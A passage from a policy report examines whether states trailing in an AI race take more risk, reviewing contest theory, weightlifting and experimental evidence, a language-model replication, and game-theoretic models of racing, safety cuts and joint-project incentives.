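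The Soviet atomic bomb, which ended that monopoly, would have made solo programs look better. Its builders were years behind, but they had information from inside the Manhattan Project, much of it from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos.

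## Do competitors who are behind take more risk in contests and experiments?

Historians have only a few technology races to compare, while sports and laboratory games provide thousands of decisions under fixed rules. In these contests, people who are slightly behind often take somewhat more risk, but those far behind may not. The experiment that most resembles an AI race gives only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

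### Why trailing makes variance attractive

Suppose a contest pays only the winner, and the leader is playing safe and will finish with exactly 100 points. The trailing player has a steady method that is equally likely to score anywhere from 85 to 95 points, so it never wins. A riskier method is equally likely to score anywhere from 66 to 106, so it wins 15% of the time. The trailing player should therefore choose the riskier method, even though it averages 86 points and the steady one averages 90. With the same spread, the riskier method would still have some chance of winning as long as its average stayed above 80.

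The same kind of gamble would hurt the leader. It would lower the leader's average to 96 and spread the result from 76 to 116, so the leader would lose about 35% of the time to a steady opponent who otherwise had no chance. Neither player's choice depends on a taste for risk. If the contest paid for each point instead of for winning, both players would do better with their steady methods.

*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* extends this reasoning to contests with several rounds and contests in which both sides can change how much their results vary. The general advice is to maximize variability in a weak position and minimize it in a strong one, though an intermediate level is best in some contests.

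### Firms that choose how risky their research is

Economists have applied the idea to firms racing to improve a product. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, models a race without a fixed end, in which each firm chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance way of moving forward. He gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard the risky one. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, let players adjust the variance continuously without changing the average. Each player earns a stream of payoffs that rises with its lead but has a floor and a ceiling. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind, because they have little left to lose, and play safe when they are far enough ahead, because they have little left to gain.

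Patience matters because a gamble may leave a player worse off now and benefit it only much later. Under a further condition, both players take risks while neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant. In that case, a state slightly ahead would take risks too, so risky behavior by a state slightly behind would not be a sign of desperation.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two contestants who move toward a goal at a steady speed of 1. Either can switch to a risky method with an average speed of 1 + π and random fluctuations of size σ. Because π can be negative, the risky method can have a worse average than the safe one, as a gamble for resurrection usually does. Whoever is ahead has a constant chance λ of winning per unit of time. The winner takes a prize P. Each contestant pays a running cost c while competing, and either can quit for good.

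If π is zero or negative, the risky method is no faster on average, and the leader never uses it. The follower uses it until the gap reaches a critical size and then quits, because it would never catch up if both contestants moved at the same steady speed. The follower takes the risk even when the risky method is much slower on average, but the critical gap is then almost zero, so only a follower who is nearly level does so. If the risky method is somewhat faster on average, the leader also switches to it when the follower is close to quitting, hoping to end the contest.

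Solving Liu's equations for π = 0 gives a critical gap proportional to σ, so a follower with a riskier gamble available will stay in the contest when further behind. Raising the leader's expected winnings per unit of time, λP, from two to ten times the running cost makes the gap about 2.8 times as wide.

A follower with no way to leap ahead has little reason to compete. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny head start can drive rivals out when leapfrogging is impossible. In *Two Ways to the Top*, however, Andrews (2016) finds that a follower who is far enough behind switches from a standard technology to a "crazy" one. The crazy technology is less likely to work, but it costs the same at any distance, while the standard one costs the follower more as the gap grows.

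Whether Liu or Andrews better describes a state far behind in AI depends on the resources a long shot requires. If it requires a data center as large as the leader's, the state will probably give up, but if it requires only a small team with an unusual idea, the state may keep trying however far behind it is.

### When the leader can copy the bet

In the points example, the trailing player's gamble succeeds 15% of the time against a leader who plays safe. If the leader takes the same kind of gamble and their results are independent, the trailing player's chance rises to about 28%. If both results depend on the same luck, the players gain or lose together, so the leader always finishes 10 points ahead.

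Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, models a research race in which two laboratories, each with a fixed budget, choose between two research paths. If they choose the same path, both succeed or both fail, as when two teams try the same material for a superconductor. If they choose different paths, their outcomes are independent.

Suppose path A works in 50% of periods and path B in 45%. If both laboratories take A, the gap between them never changes. If the laggard takes B instead, it gains a step 22.5% of the time and loses one 27.5%. The laggard falls further behind on average, but it has no other way to catch up. The leader would prefer to take B too, which would keep the gap fixed. Because the laboratories choose simultaneously, each has to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium the leader takes A more often and the laggard takes B more often. The gap therefore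 tends to widen.

Cabral proves this when the leader is well ahead and the paths are almost equally good. If A is much better than B, both laboratories take A. The result also depends on having only two competitors. In a two-boat sailing race, the leading boat can copy every move the other makes, which sailors call covering, but with more boats it can't cover them all.

*Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants chose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy. In theory, the best choice depends on how closely the two players' risky outcomes are correlated and on how large a lead one player has. Participants mostly followed the theory. When outcomes are closely correlated, a leader who gambles may be matching the laggard's gamble to protect the lead.

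A leading AI state could copy some of a laggard's gambles. If the laggard tries an unorthodox training method that would work for anyone, a leader with far more computing power can test it alongside its main program, an option Cabral's leader doesn't have. Cabral suspects that a leader who sees the rival's choice first would gain a further advantage, so a laggard has reason to keep its method secret. Copying works less well against a laggard that skips safety tests, because whether a developer avoids an accident depends partly on its own luck. A leader that also skipped the tests would add a second gamble, as in the version of the points example where the trailing player's chance rises to 28%.

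### Weightlifters who trail

Risk-taking is unusually easy to observe in professional weightlifting because lifters have to announce a weight before each attempt. Each lifter gets three attempts at each of two types of lift, and the best successful lift of each type counts toward the final score. A heavier weight is worth more if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 41,550 attempts by 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and the world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. They compared the weights lifters announced at different ranks, controlling for the individual, the competition and the year. Moving from first to sixth place raised the announced weight by 1.8 kg, which is half the usual increase between attempts but only a little over 1% of the average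 weight on the bar. Below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and below 17th place lifters took no more risk than the leader.

Genakos and Pagliero attribute the decline to the shrinking chance of catching up. The prizes may also matter, because only the top three win medals and the gold medalist gets most of the fame. A lifter in sixth place can still reach the podium with one good lift, but a lifter in 20th probably can't. For realistic numbers, a risk-averse person who cared only about the kilograms lifted would turn down most of these increases. The lifters' choices are therefore closer to gambling for resurrection than the disease problem that researchers gave to politicians, in which both options had the same average outcome.

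Leaders also did worse under pressure. A lifter was at least 10% more likely to succeed with a given weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first. A trailing competitor therefore has some reason to play steadily and wait for the leader to make a mistake.

Other sports give less support to the idea that trailing competitors take risks. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examines professional teams with clear incentives and unequal starting positions. It finds no support for the prediction that those behind take more risk in the final stage because they have nothing to lose. Ice hockey coaches may even be too cautious. A team losing near the end can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which makes goals at both ends more likely. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations*, Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown modeled this choice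 and concluded that it can be a sound move but coaches often make it too late.

### An experiment about an AI race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published a more direct test, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. They mention one partial precedent, a 2002 patent-race experiment by Daniel Zizzo, in which participants also made repeated decisions under uncertainty.

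In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe moves also created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always played Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

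Under that last rule, a player who is sure to lose has a reason to play Unsafe in every round, because it earns more and can do no harm. The failing bank's owners are in a similar position, since their losses stop once their stake is worth nothing. A real AI developer could suffer an accident whether it was ahead or behind, so the game probably exaggerates the temptation to take risks when losing.

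Participants' choices differed little with the maximum risk, although it greatly changed the expected payoff from choosing Unsafe. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. Two who always chose Safe could expect 59 each.

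Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance. They expected less Unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups played Unsafe almost equally often. They also expected players' moves to reflect their attitudes to risk, but the measure of those attitudes, a choice among six gambles, did not predict how people played. The 10% group did play Unsafe more often, but they added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

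### Did falling behind drive unsafe choices?

The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, which Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their main hypotheses failed. The analysis estimates how the odds of an Unsafe move depend on a player's lead, both players' previous moves and the player's first move. The effect of position depends on what happened in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients gives the following pattern.

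| Previous round | Effect of being one step further behind on the odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 34% higher |
| Only the opponent played Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Only the player played Unsafe | 16% lower |
| Both played Unsafe | 19% lower |

The headline finding depends on the first row, whose p-value of 0.048 is just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Leaving out the player's first move raises the p-value to 0.113, and a related regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives 0.064. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and there is stronger statistical evidence for the interaction behind this reversal (p = 0.011) than for the headline effect. Players chose Unsafe in more than half of their moves, so the first row probably describes a minority of rounds.

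A simpler version of the analysis, which assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, suggests that players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. This doesn't show that leading makes people take more risk, because choosing Unsafe is also how players get ahead. The same problem affects every comparison between leaders and laggards in this game. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of position from the habits that put players there.

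The opponent's last move was a stronger predictor. In the specification that gives 0.048 for position, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 80% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe (p = 0.002). Players may have been retaliating or trying not to lose ground, but the analysis can't establish cause. Even with every variable included, the analysis predicts individual choices poorly.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of how strategies spread through a population, and it roughly reproduces the differences between the groups. Its players always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or open with one of the two and then copy their opponent. None of these strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model supports the idea that the opponent's behavior matters but adds no evidence about the effect of falling behind.

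### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the game with language models as players in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). They also reanalyzed the human data and got almost exactly the same coefficients, so the weak result for position isn't due to a calculation error.

Being ahead or behind affected some models more than others. In a statistical analysis of what predicted each player's next move, the gap between the players accounted for 44% of the predictive weight for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 14% for humans and 4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For humans and Claude Sonnet 5, the opponent's last move accounted for about half of the weight.

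Pham and colleagues then examined rank in races with three to five players, using two small OpenAI models. With no assigned personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurs because models that often choose Unsafe tend to become leaders. The other model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time at every rank when it had no assigned personality, and how often it did so depended mainly on the personality it was given.

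These results are weak evidence of how people behave when they trail. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a different small model could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A government that used language models to simulate a rival's choices could get opposite answers about the effect of falling behind just by changing how it described the rival's leaders.

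### What carries over to governments

The reasoning in the points example applies to any competitor, including a state, as long as coming first is worth far more than coming second. The weightlifting evidence suggests that being behind increases risk-taking modestly, and most among competitors who can still catch up. If governments behave similarly, the state in second or third place in AI is more likely to gamble than the one in tenth, unless the tenth has found a long shot that takes few resources.

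A lifter knows their exact rank and has only a few attempts left, but a government has to guess how far ahead its rival is and how long the race will last. Secrecy could lead it to underestimate the gap, in which case it may think steady effort will be enough, or to overestimate the gap, in which case it may gamble early or give up.

The finding about opponents may be more useful, although it comes from people playing for a few pounds. If states respond to a rival's conduct as the participants did, a laggard might cut safety work because the leader had done so, however far behind it was. A leader that visibly kept up its safety work could then reduce the risks that others take. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because its players could see every move their opponent made and governments usually can't.

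None of these contests offered a guaranteed share to a competitor who agreed to stop. Quitting pays nothing in Liu's model, but a payment is easy to add. Suppose the leader's expected winnings per unit of time are ten times the running cost, the risky method is as fast on average as the steady one, and discounting of the future is negligible. If quitting paid 5% of the prize, the follower would give up at a gap about 17% smaller than if it paid nothing. If it paid 20%, the gap would be about 45% smaller. A small share would therefore persuade a state that was already close to giving up to stop, but a state only slightly behind would keep gambling.

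## What do models of the AI race predict for the state behind?

A state that gambles on AI could cause a disaster that harms both itself and its rival. This gives it a reason for caution that a weightlifter lacks, since a failed gamble in weightlifting hurts only the lifter's own chances. Formal work on this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams that can move faster by giving up safety. In the model, a second team that is too far behind gains nothing by cutting safety, and hostility between the teams makes disaster more likely.

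Later models agree about hostility, but some predict that a state far behind will hold back, while others predict that it will race. Much of this disagreement comes from whether the model assumes that an attempt that loses the race can still cause a disaster.

### When cutting corners pays

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each round, the states see each other's level and choose whether to wait or deploy, and at the end of the round each state's level may rise by one. A state can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. More powerful versions are more likely to win, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster than one a level below. A state that reaches level 3 can win safely and with certainty,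 so states have a reason to wait.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Here e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1. If e is 0.3, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster.

Consider a laggard at level 1 whose rival is at level 2. In a simplified version of its choice, it is sure to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −e. If it deploys, there is a probability h that the attempt ends the race in either victory or disaster, including a probability d of disaster. If the attempt does neither, the laggard is back where it started. Deploying is therefore worth −d − (1 − h)e, which is better than −e when:

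d < e × h

If enmity (e) is 0.3 and deploying has a 50% chance of ending the race (h), the laggard deploys when the risk of disaster is below 15%. If its technology is so far behind that h is only 10%, the limit falls to 3%. A distant laggard therefore holds back, because deploying would be dangerous and unlikely to bring victory. Greater enmity raises the limit, so with e at 0.6 the more capable laggard would accept a risk of up to 30%. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would not cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might.

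Each state in the model picks the option with the best average payoff and has no taste for risk itself, but the result can still resemble the failing bank's bet. Suppose e is 0.3, h is 50% and d is 10%. Deploying improves the laggard's payoff from −0.30 to −0.25. The leader, which would otherwise have won and received 0, now expects −0.22, so it loses more than four times what the laggard gains. Unlike the bank's owners, the laggard suffers as much as anyone if the gamble ends in disaster.

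### How safer technology can make the race more dangerous

In one of the paper's examples, e is 0.3 and a laggard's attempt ends the race half the time. A cautious deployment, one level below a state's limit, has a 5% risk of disaster, and each state has a 25% chance of gaining a level in each round. The laggard's limit is about 17% in the full model, compared with 15% in the simplified version. It is higher because the leader might cause a disaster while the laggard waits, which makes waiting a little worse than the simplified version assumes.

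In the table below, a "rushed" deployment is one at the limit of a state's knowledge. The thresholds come from the paper, and the last column comes from solving the model with the paper's settings.

| Risk of a rushed deployment | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 17% | Both rush | About 18% |
| Just over 17% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys cautiously, but both rush if the laggard catches up | About 9% |
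| Just over 20% | Both wait, and both deploy cautiously if the laggard catches up | About 4% |

Where several stable outcomes are possible, these figures assume that the states settle on the safest one.

Most of the increase from 9% to 18% comes from the leader, and the laggard's own attempts add less than one percentage point. The state with the more powerful version gets the first attempt, so a leader that expects the laggard to rush will rush too, hoping to win before the laggard has its turn. This means a laggard can make a race much more dangerous by being ready to try, even if it has little chance of winning.

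Safety research can also backfire. If it cut the chance that a rushed deployment causes disaster from 21% to 16%, both states would start to rush, and the overall chance of disaster would rise from about 4% to 17%. Further improvements would reduce the overall risk, but it would not return to 4% until a rushed deployment was very safe.

### When catching up lowers the danger

Suppose a rushed deployment in that example has an 18% chance of causing disaster. The overall chance of disaster is then about 9% while one state is behind and 19% once it catches up, because two equal states both rush.

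A more hostile race can have the opposite effect. Suppose e is 0.95, so losing is almost as bad as a disaster. Each time the laggard deploys its best version, it has a 3% chance of victory and an 11% chance of disaster; otherwise the race continues. The laggard still deploys it, because waiting would almost certainly mean defeat. At level 2, it could deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1% risk of disaster, and would prefer that one. If each round brings only a 1% chance of a new level of knowledge, the overall chance of disaster is about 41% while the laggard is behind and 7% once it has caught up.

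On this reasoning, other countries could make a hostile race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. Stafford and colleagues mention both options but caution against relying on them and suggest reducing enmity may work better. Helping a laggard catch up only partway could be the worst choice, since it might turn a state that would have waited into one capable enough to gamble. Stolen technology could have the same effect.

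### A leader that pauses while the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues reach a different conclusion about distance. In their model, two states compete to build AI far beyond human ability, and each chooses to race or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and moves more slowly, but it can still win. The model has five quantities:

- **Δ** is the leader's advantage in capability.
- **σ** is uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less the leader's advantage decides the result.
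- **s** is the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
- **W** is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
- **C** is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win. Both states pay it, whichever of them won.

If both states make the same choice, the laggard wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/σ)), which is 11.9% when Δ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2. If only the laggard races, its odds rise by a factor of exp((1 − s)/σ) = exp(0.75), or about 2.1, which raises its chance of winning to 22.3%.

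If the value of a safe win, W, is 1, pausing is worth 0.119 to the laggard when the leader also pauses. Racing is worth 0.223 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the harm from losing control of its AI. The factor of 0.223 applies to both terms because the laggard has to win before it can enjoy the prize or lose control. The two options are equal when C is about 2.1, so the laggard races unless the harm from losing control is at least that many times the value of a safe win.

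The leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race. Pausing gives it a 77.7% chance of a safe win. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 88.1%, but it would keep control in only 85% of those cases, so its chance of a safe win would fall to 74.9%. With these numbers the leader pauses at any positive C, whatever the laggard does.

Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". The chance of losing control is 3.3%, which is 15% of the laggard's 22.3% chance of winning. It would be 15% if both states raced and zero if both paused. They base the 15% figure on their reading of expert surveys, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

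Whether a government would put C above 2.1 depends on how bad it thinks defeat would be. On Stafford and colleagues' scale, a C of 2.1 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.32, so a government would race if it considered losing the race at least a third as bad as losing control of AI. It would pause if it expected loss of control to mean human extinction and defeat to mean only a lower rank.

Pausing is more attractive to the laggard when a safe loss still has some value. If W is 0.7, so that a safe loss is worth 30% of a win, the laggard's threshold for pausing falls from 2.1 to about 1.2. If a safe loss is worth more than about 68% of a win, the laggard pauses at any positive cost.

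Falling further behind has the opposite effect. If the states are equal and the other one pauses, a state races if C is below 0.76. That threshold rises to 2.1 at the gap in the example, and to about 2.5 for a state hopelessly far behind. A state far behind is therefore the most willing to race in this model, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it holds back.

### Deploying first in self-defense

A laggard might also deploy early because it thinks its rival is about to do the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* studies this motive in a race between two equal states.

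Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first, and deploying costs 10. There is an 80% chance that the AI is safe and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses 500. The state that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30. The other state gains nothing but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it expects −0.2 × 500 = −100. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a state that expects its rival to deploy would rather go first.

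A worse catastrophe does not deter the states from deploying. If each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the first to deploy would expect −130 and the other −200, so going first would still be better by 70. The paper calls the conditions in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because states expect a loss from deploying in more cases but still have reason to do it.

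The paper discusses a lagging state but does not model one formally. It suggests that monitoring could calm a race for years but cause a rush near the end. A state that learned its rival was about to finish might deploy an unfinished, unsafe system in self-defense.

The paper's equations only partly support this argument, because the loss from a catastrophe cancels out only if both systems are equally safe. Suppose the leader's system is 80% likely to be safe and the laggard's unfinished one only 60%. The laggard then expects −150 if it deploys first and −100 if it lets the leader go ahead, so it should wait. Deploying first would make sense only if its system were at least 68% likely to be safe, or 74% if the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a laggard that knows its system is less safe than the leader's.

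Governments may misjudge whose system is safer. According to the paper, a state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to go first, and this reason grows with the size of the potential catastrophe. A laggard that wrongly trusted its own engineers, or wrongly distrusted the leader's, could deploy a dangerous system believing it was protecting everyone.

### Can the loser cause a disaster?

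In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters. A state far behind can race at little risk because it will probably lose, and its poor precautions will then make no difference. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a deployment can cause a disaster even if it had little chance of winning, so the same state has good reason to wait.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also assume that a loser can do harm. If either of their two countries speeds up at the expense of safety, both pay a cost when AGI arrives, whichever country builds it. A country facing a cautious rival should therefore speed up only if

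(increase in its chance of coming first) × (value of first place − value of second place) > shared cost

The condition for racing between equal countries can also be applied to a laggard. With the numbers from Roussel and colleagues, racing against a rival that pauses raises an equal competitor's chance of finishing first from 50% to about 68%, and a laggard's from 12% to 22%. If first place is worth 1 more than second, the equal competitor would accept a shared harm of up to 0.18, but the laggard only 0.10, so being behind makes a state more cautious once a losing attempt can cause harm.

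The laggard's race can be harmless if the danger depends only on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their main cooperative outcome, the company behind always develops at full speed, which isn't a gamble because it adds no danger until that company catches up. The leader may stop or slow down while the other catches up, and the two then advance only as fast as safety research allows.

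| Model | What can cause a disaster | What a state far behind does |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | Any deployment below level 3 | Waits |
| Abraham and colleagues, applied to a laggard | Haste by either country | Is more cautious than an equal |
| Roussel and colleagues | Haste by the winner | Races more readily than an equal |
| Fudenberg and Koh, cooperative outcome | The most advanced system | Races without adding danger |

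*Strategic Preemption* has no row because its states are equals.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) varies how much the eventual loser affects safety, and finds that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect grows relative to the winner's. Its model also suggests that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut safety drastically when they learn they are close.

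Real programs can do harm without winning. Stafford and colleagues mention that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and that criminals stole cyberweapons that the American government had developed. A lagging AI program could likewise lose control of a system too weak to give its owner dominance but strong enough to do great damage. It is less clear whether such a system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, especially if the leader had much better AI to contain it.

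This uncertainty greatly affects the choice between a solo program and a coalition share. In the earlier break-even example, a state offered a share worth 0.05 needed a 4.1% chance of success to justify going alone. A 15% risk of a disaster twice as bad for the state as winning is good raises that threshold to about 7.5% if only a program that reaches AGI first can cause the disaster, and to about 41% if a failed program is equally dangerous. A government that thinks its solo program would be harmless unless it won could therefore reject a share that it would accept if it thought a losing program was just as dangerous.

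### Which predictions hold up?

**Hostility.** The prediction that hostility encourages risk-taking holds under most changes to the models. Armstrong and colleagues find it with two or more teams, and Stafford and colleagues find that greater enmity never lowers the overall risk in their main model. A larger winner's advantage has a similar effect in the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Abraham and colleagues. Stafford and colleagues also found that their main results held when a disaster harmed only the deploying state rather than everyone, and when they removed the perfectly safe third level.

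The prediction that a capable state close behind the leader will cut corners on safety is fairly robust, but it holds only if the rivals are hostile enough and the leader doesn't win first. The effect of catching up is less predictable, since it can make the race safer or more dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues get similar results with three states. One leader with two laggards is safest when hostility is low or the laggards are weak, and a three-way tie is safest when hostility is high and even less advanced technology works well. They suspect that adding competitors would generally increase the danger, because each would be less likely to win if it waited until the technology was safe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that, beyond a certain number of competitors, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected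 value for them.

The main models leave out attitudes to risk, so a lagging state in them cuts corners because of the payoffs, not because it enjoys a gamble. A state that considered defeat as bad as disaster would have an e of 1 and would deploy whenever it had any chance of winning, much like a state below a survival threshold. The effect of overweighting small probabilities, as prospect theory describes, is less obvious, because a government might exaggerate a small chance of disaster as well as a 3% chance of victory.

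**A share for the loser.** Some of these models give the loser part of the prize, but none offers a state a share in a joint project in return for giving up its own program. In the example from *Strategic Preemption*, giving the second state 5% of the prize reduces the advantage of going first from 70 to 62, so both states would still want to deploy. Going first would stop being worthwhile only if the second state's portion reached about 44%. The second state receives this portion even if it races and loses, whereas a joint project could make its share depend on not racing.

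## Can a joint project offer enough to keep a lagging state in?

A small share is enough to keep in a lagging state that has a 3% chance of succeeding alone, provided the state believes the promise. Suppose a solo program costs nothing extra and leaves the state with nothing if it fails. A risk-neutral state would then accept any guaranteed share above 3%. If it sees only a 50% chance that the other members will keep their word, the promised share must exceed 6%, because 0.5 × 6% = 3%. The threshold rises to 12% if that chance is 25%, and to 30% if it is 10%.

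These figures assume that a betrayed state gets nothing. If it could restart its own program with a 1% chance of success, a promise of 5% would be enough in the even-chance case. A project can therefore offer its members less if it lets them keep some chips and engineers.

A larger promise may also be harder to believe, because the leader saves more by breaking it. Suppose a promised 1% share is 90% likely to be paid, and each further percentage point lowers that chance by ten points. The best possible promise is then a 5% share with a 50% chance of being paid, which is worth 2.5%. A state with a 3% chance of winning on its own would turn down every offer. Even an offer worth more than competing alone could fall below what the country's voters consider fair.

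### Why the leader might stop paying

Once the leader is far enough ahead, it may no longer have a reason to compensate a lagging member. A member that has closed its own program can no longer threaten to race, so the leader loses little by cutting it off. Powell shows how large a shift in power must be for this commitment problem to cause war.

In his model, two states divide a stream of income, and either can fight for all of it, but war destroys part of it. Suppose a declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance next year, and war destroys 20% of the income. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the total. Next year the rising state could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% from a war, so it would not settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 36%. The rising state could hand over everything this year, but one year's income adds little for a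 state that cares about the long run. The declining state therefore fights now, although both would do better with a settlement that neither could later break.

If the lagging state's chance of winning a war were going to fall only to 30%, the rising state could credibly leave it up to 44% of the income, and the two could avoid war. When war destroys 20% of the income and both states are patient, a settlement is impossible only if the lagging state's chance of winning falls by more than 25 percentage points.

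This is why states that expect to weaken sometimes start preventive wars, and a laggard might start a solo program for the same reason. AGI could shift power faster than economic growth usually does, which would make promises about the years afterward especially hard to believe.

Closing a national program also weakens a state in every later negotiation. Powell compares such concessions to giving up the Golan Heights, land that also has military value. He analyzes a model by James Fearon in which a state keeps making concessions without fighting as long as each one weakens it only slightly, but a concession that weakens it sharply can lead to war. A laggard might therefore hand over its chips in stages even if it would refuse to close its program all at once, though it could end up just as dependent.

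A state that likes risk may still accept a deal. Powell points out that war is a costly lottery, so even states that enjoy risk would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no fighting. A joint project could likewise offer a laggard a 3% chance of controlling the resulting AGI instead of a fixed share. The laggard would get its small chance of winning without paying for its own program, but the leader would have to honor the result if the laggard won.

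Peace can also become too expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote that the cost of staying ready to strike the Soviet Union might eventually drive the United States to war or dictatorship. A laggard that expected to spend heavily for decades on defenses against another country's AGI could reason similarly, even if it thought they would work.

### Paying with technology instead of money

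In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behavior. One way to provide such rewards is by sharing technology with the lagging state. In the working draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states racing toward "transformative AI", a breakthrough that plays the same role as AGI does in this report.

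In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery, cause an accident that harms both states, or do both. Discoveries are useful in themselves, and more profitable while the rival lacks them. Nobody knows in advance which discovery will bring the breakthrough. Once it comes, the winner benefits in every later period and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If either side cheats, the deal ends and the race resumes. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

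Cash can fail because it lets the gap grow. As the leader pulls ahead, the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens, and the leader becomes willing to pay less. Eventually the leader could stop paying without restarting the race. The laggard would want to resume racing just before that point, so the leader would stop paying a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first. A single large payment at the start fails too, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

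Cash can still keep a lagging state in the project, for instance when discoveries come so slowly that the state can expect payments for a long time. Offering technology works better when useful discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off.

However, the deal covers only the period before the breakthrough. The leader keeps the final discovery, and the laggard then suffers the full harm of losing. A coalition share would provide most of its benefits after AGI arrives, and in the model the leader has no reason to provide them then. The deal is also less attractive to the laggard when AGI looks close, because the laggard can expect to receive little technology before the deal ends.

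### How far behind is too far?

A deal might be easiest to reach when the laggard is far behind. Stafford and Trager describe a **Hopeless Laggard effect**, in which a laggard beyond a certain gap either accepts shared technology or gives up even without it. The effect holds when ordinary discoveries bring small benefits.

If discoveries are more valuable, a laggard with almost no hope of winning still does research for the sake of the discoveries, but it poses too little threat for the leader to share anything. The two states can then avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which is the **Goldilocks effect**. If discoveries are more valuable still, they cannot reach a deal at any gap.

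In the paper's example, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so a leader working alone would need 25 periods on average. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

| Discoveries separating the states | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Would cooperate | Race |
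| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would cooperate | Defects | Race |

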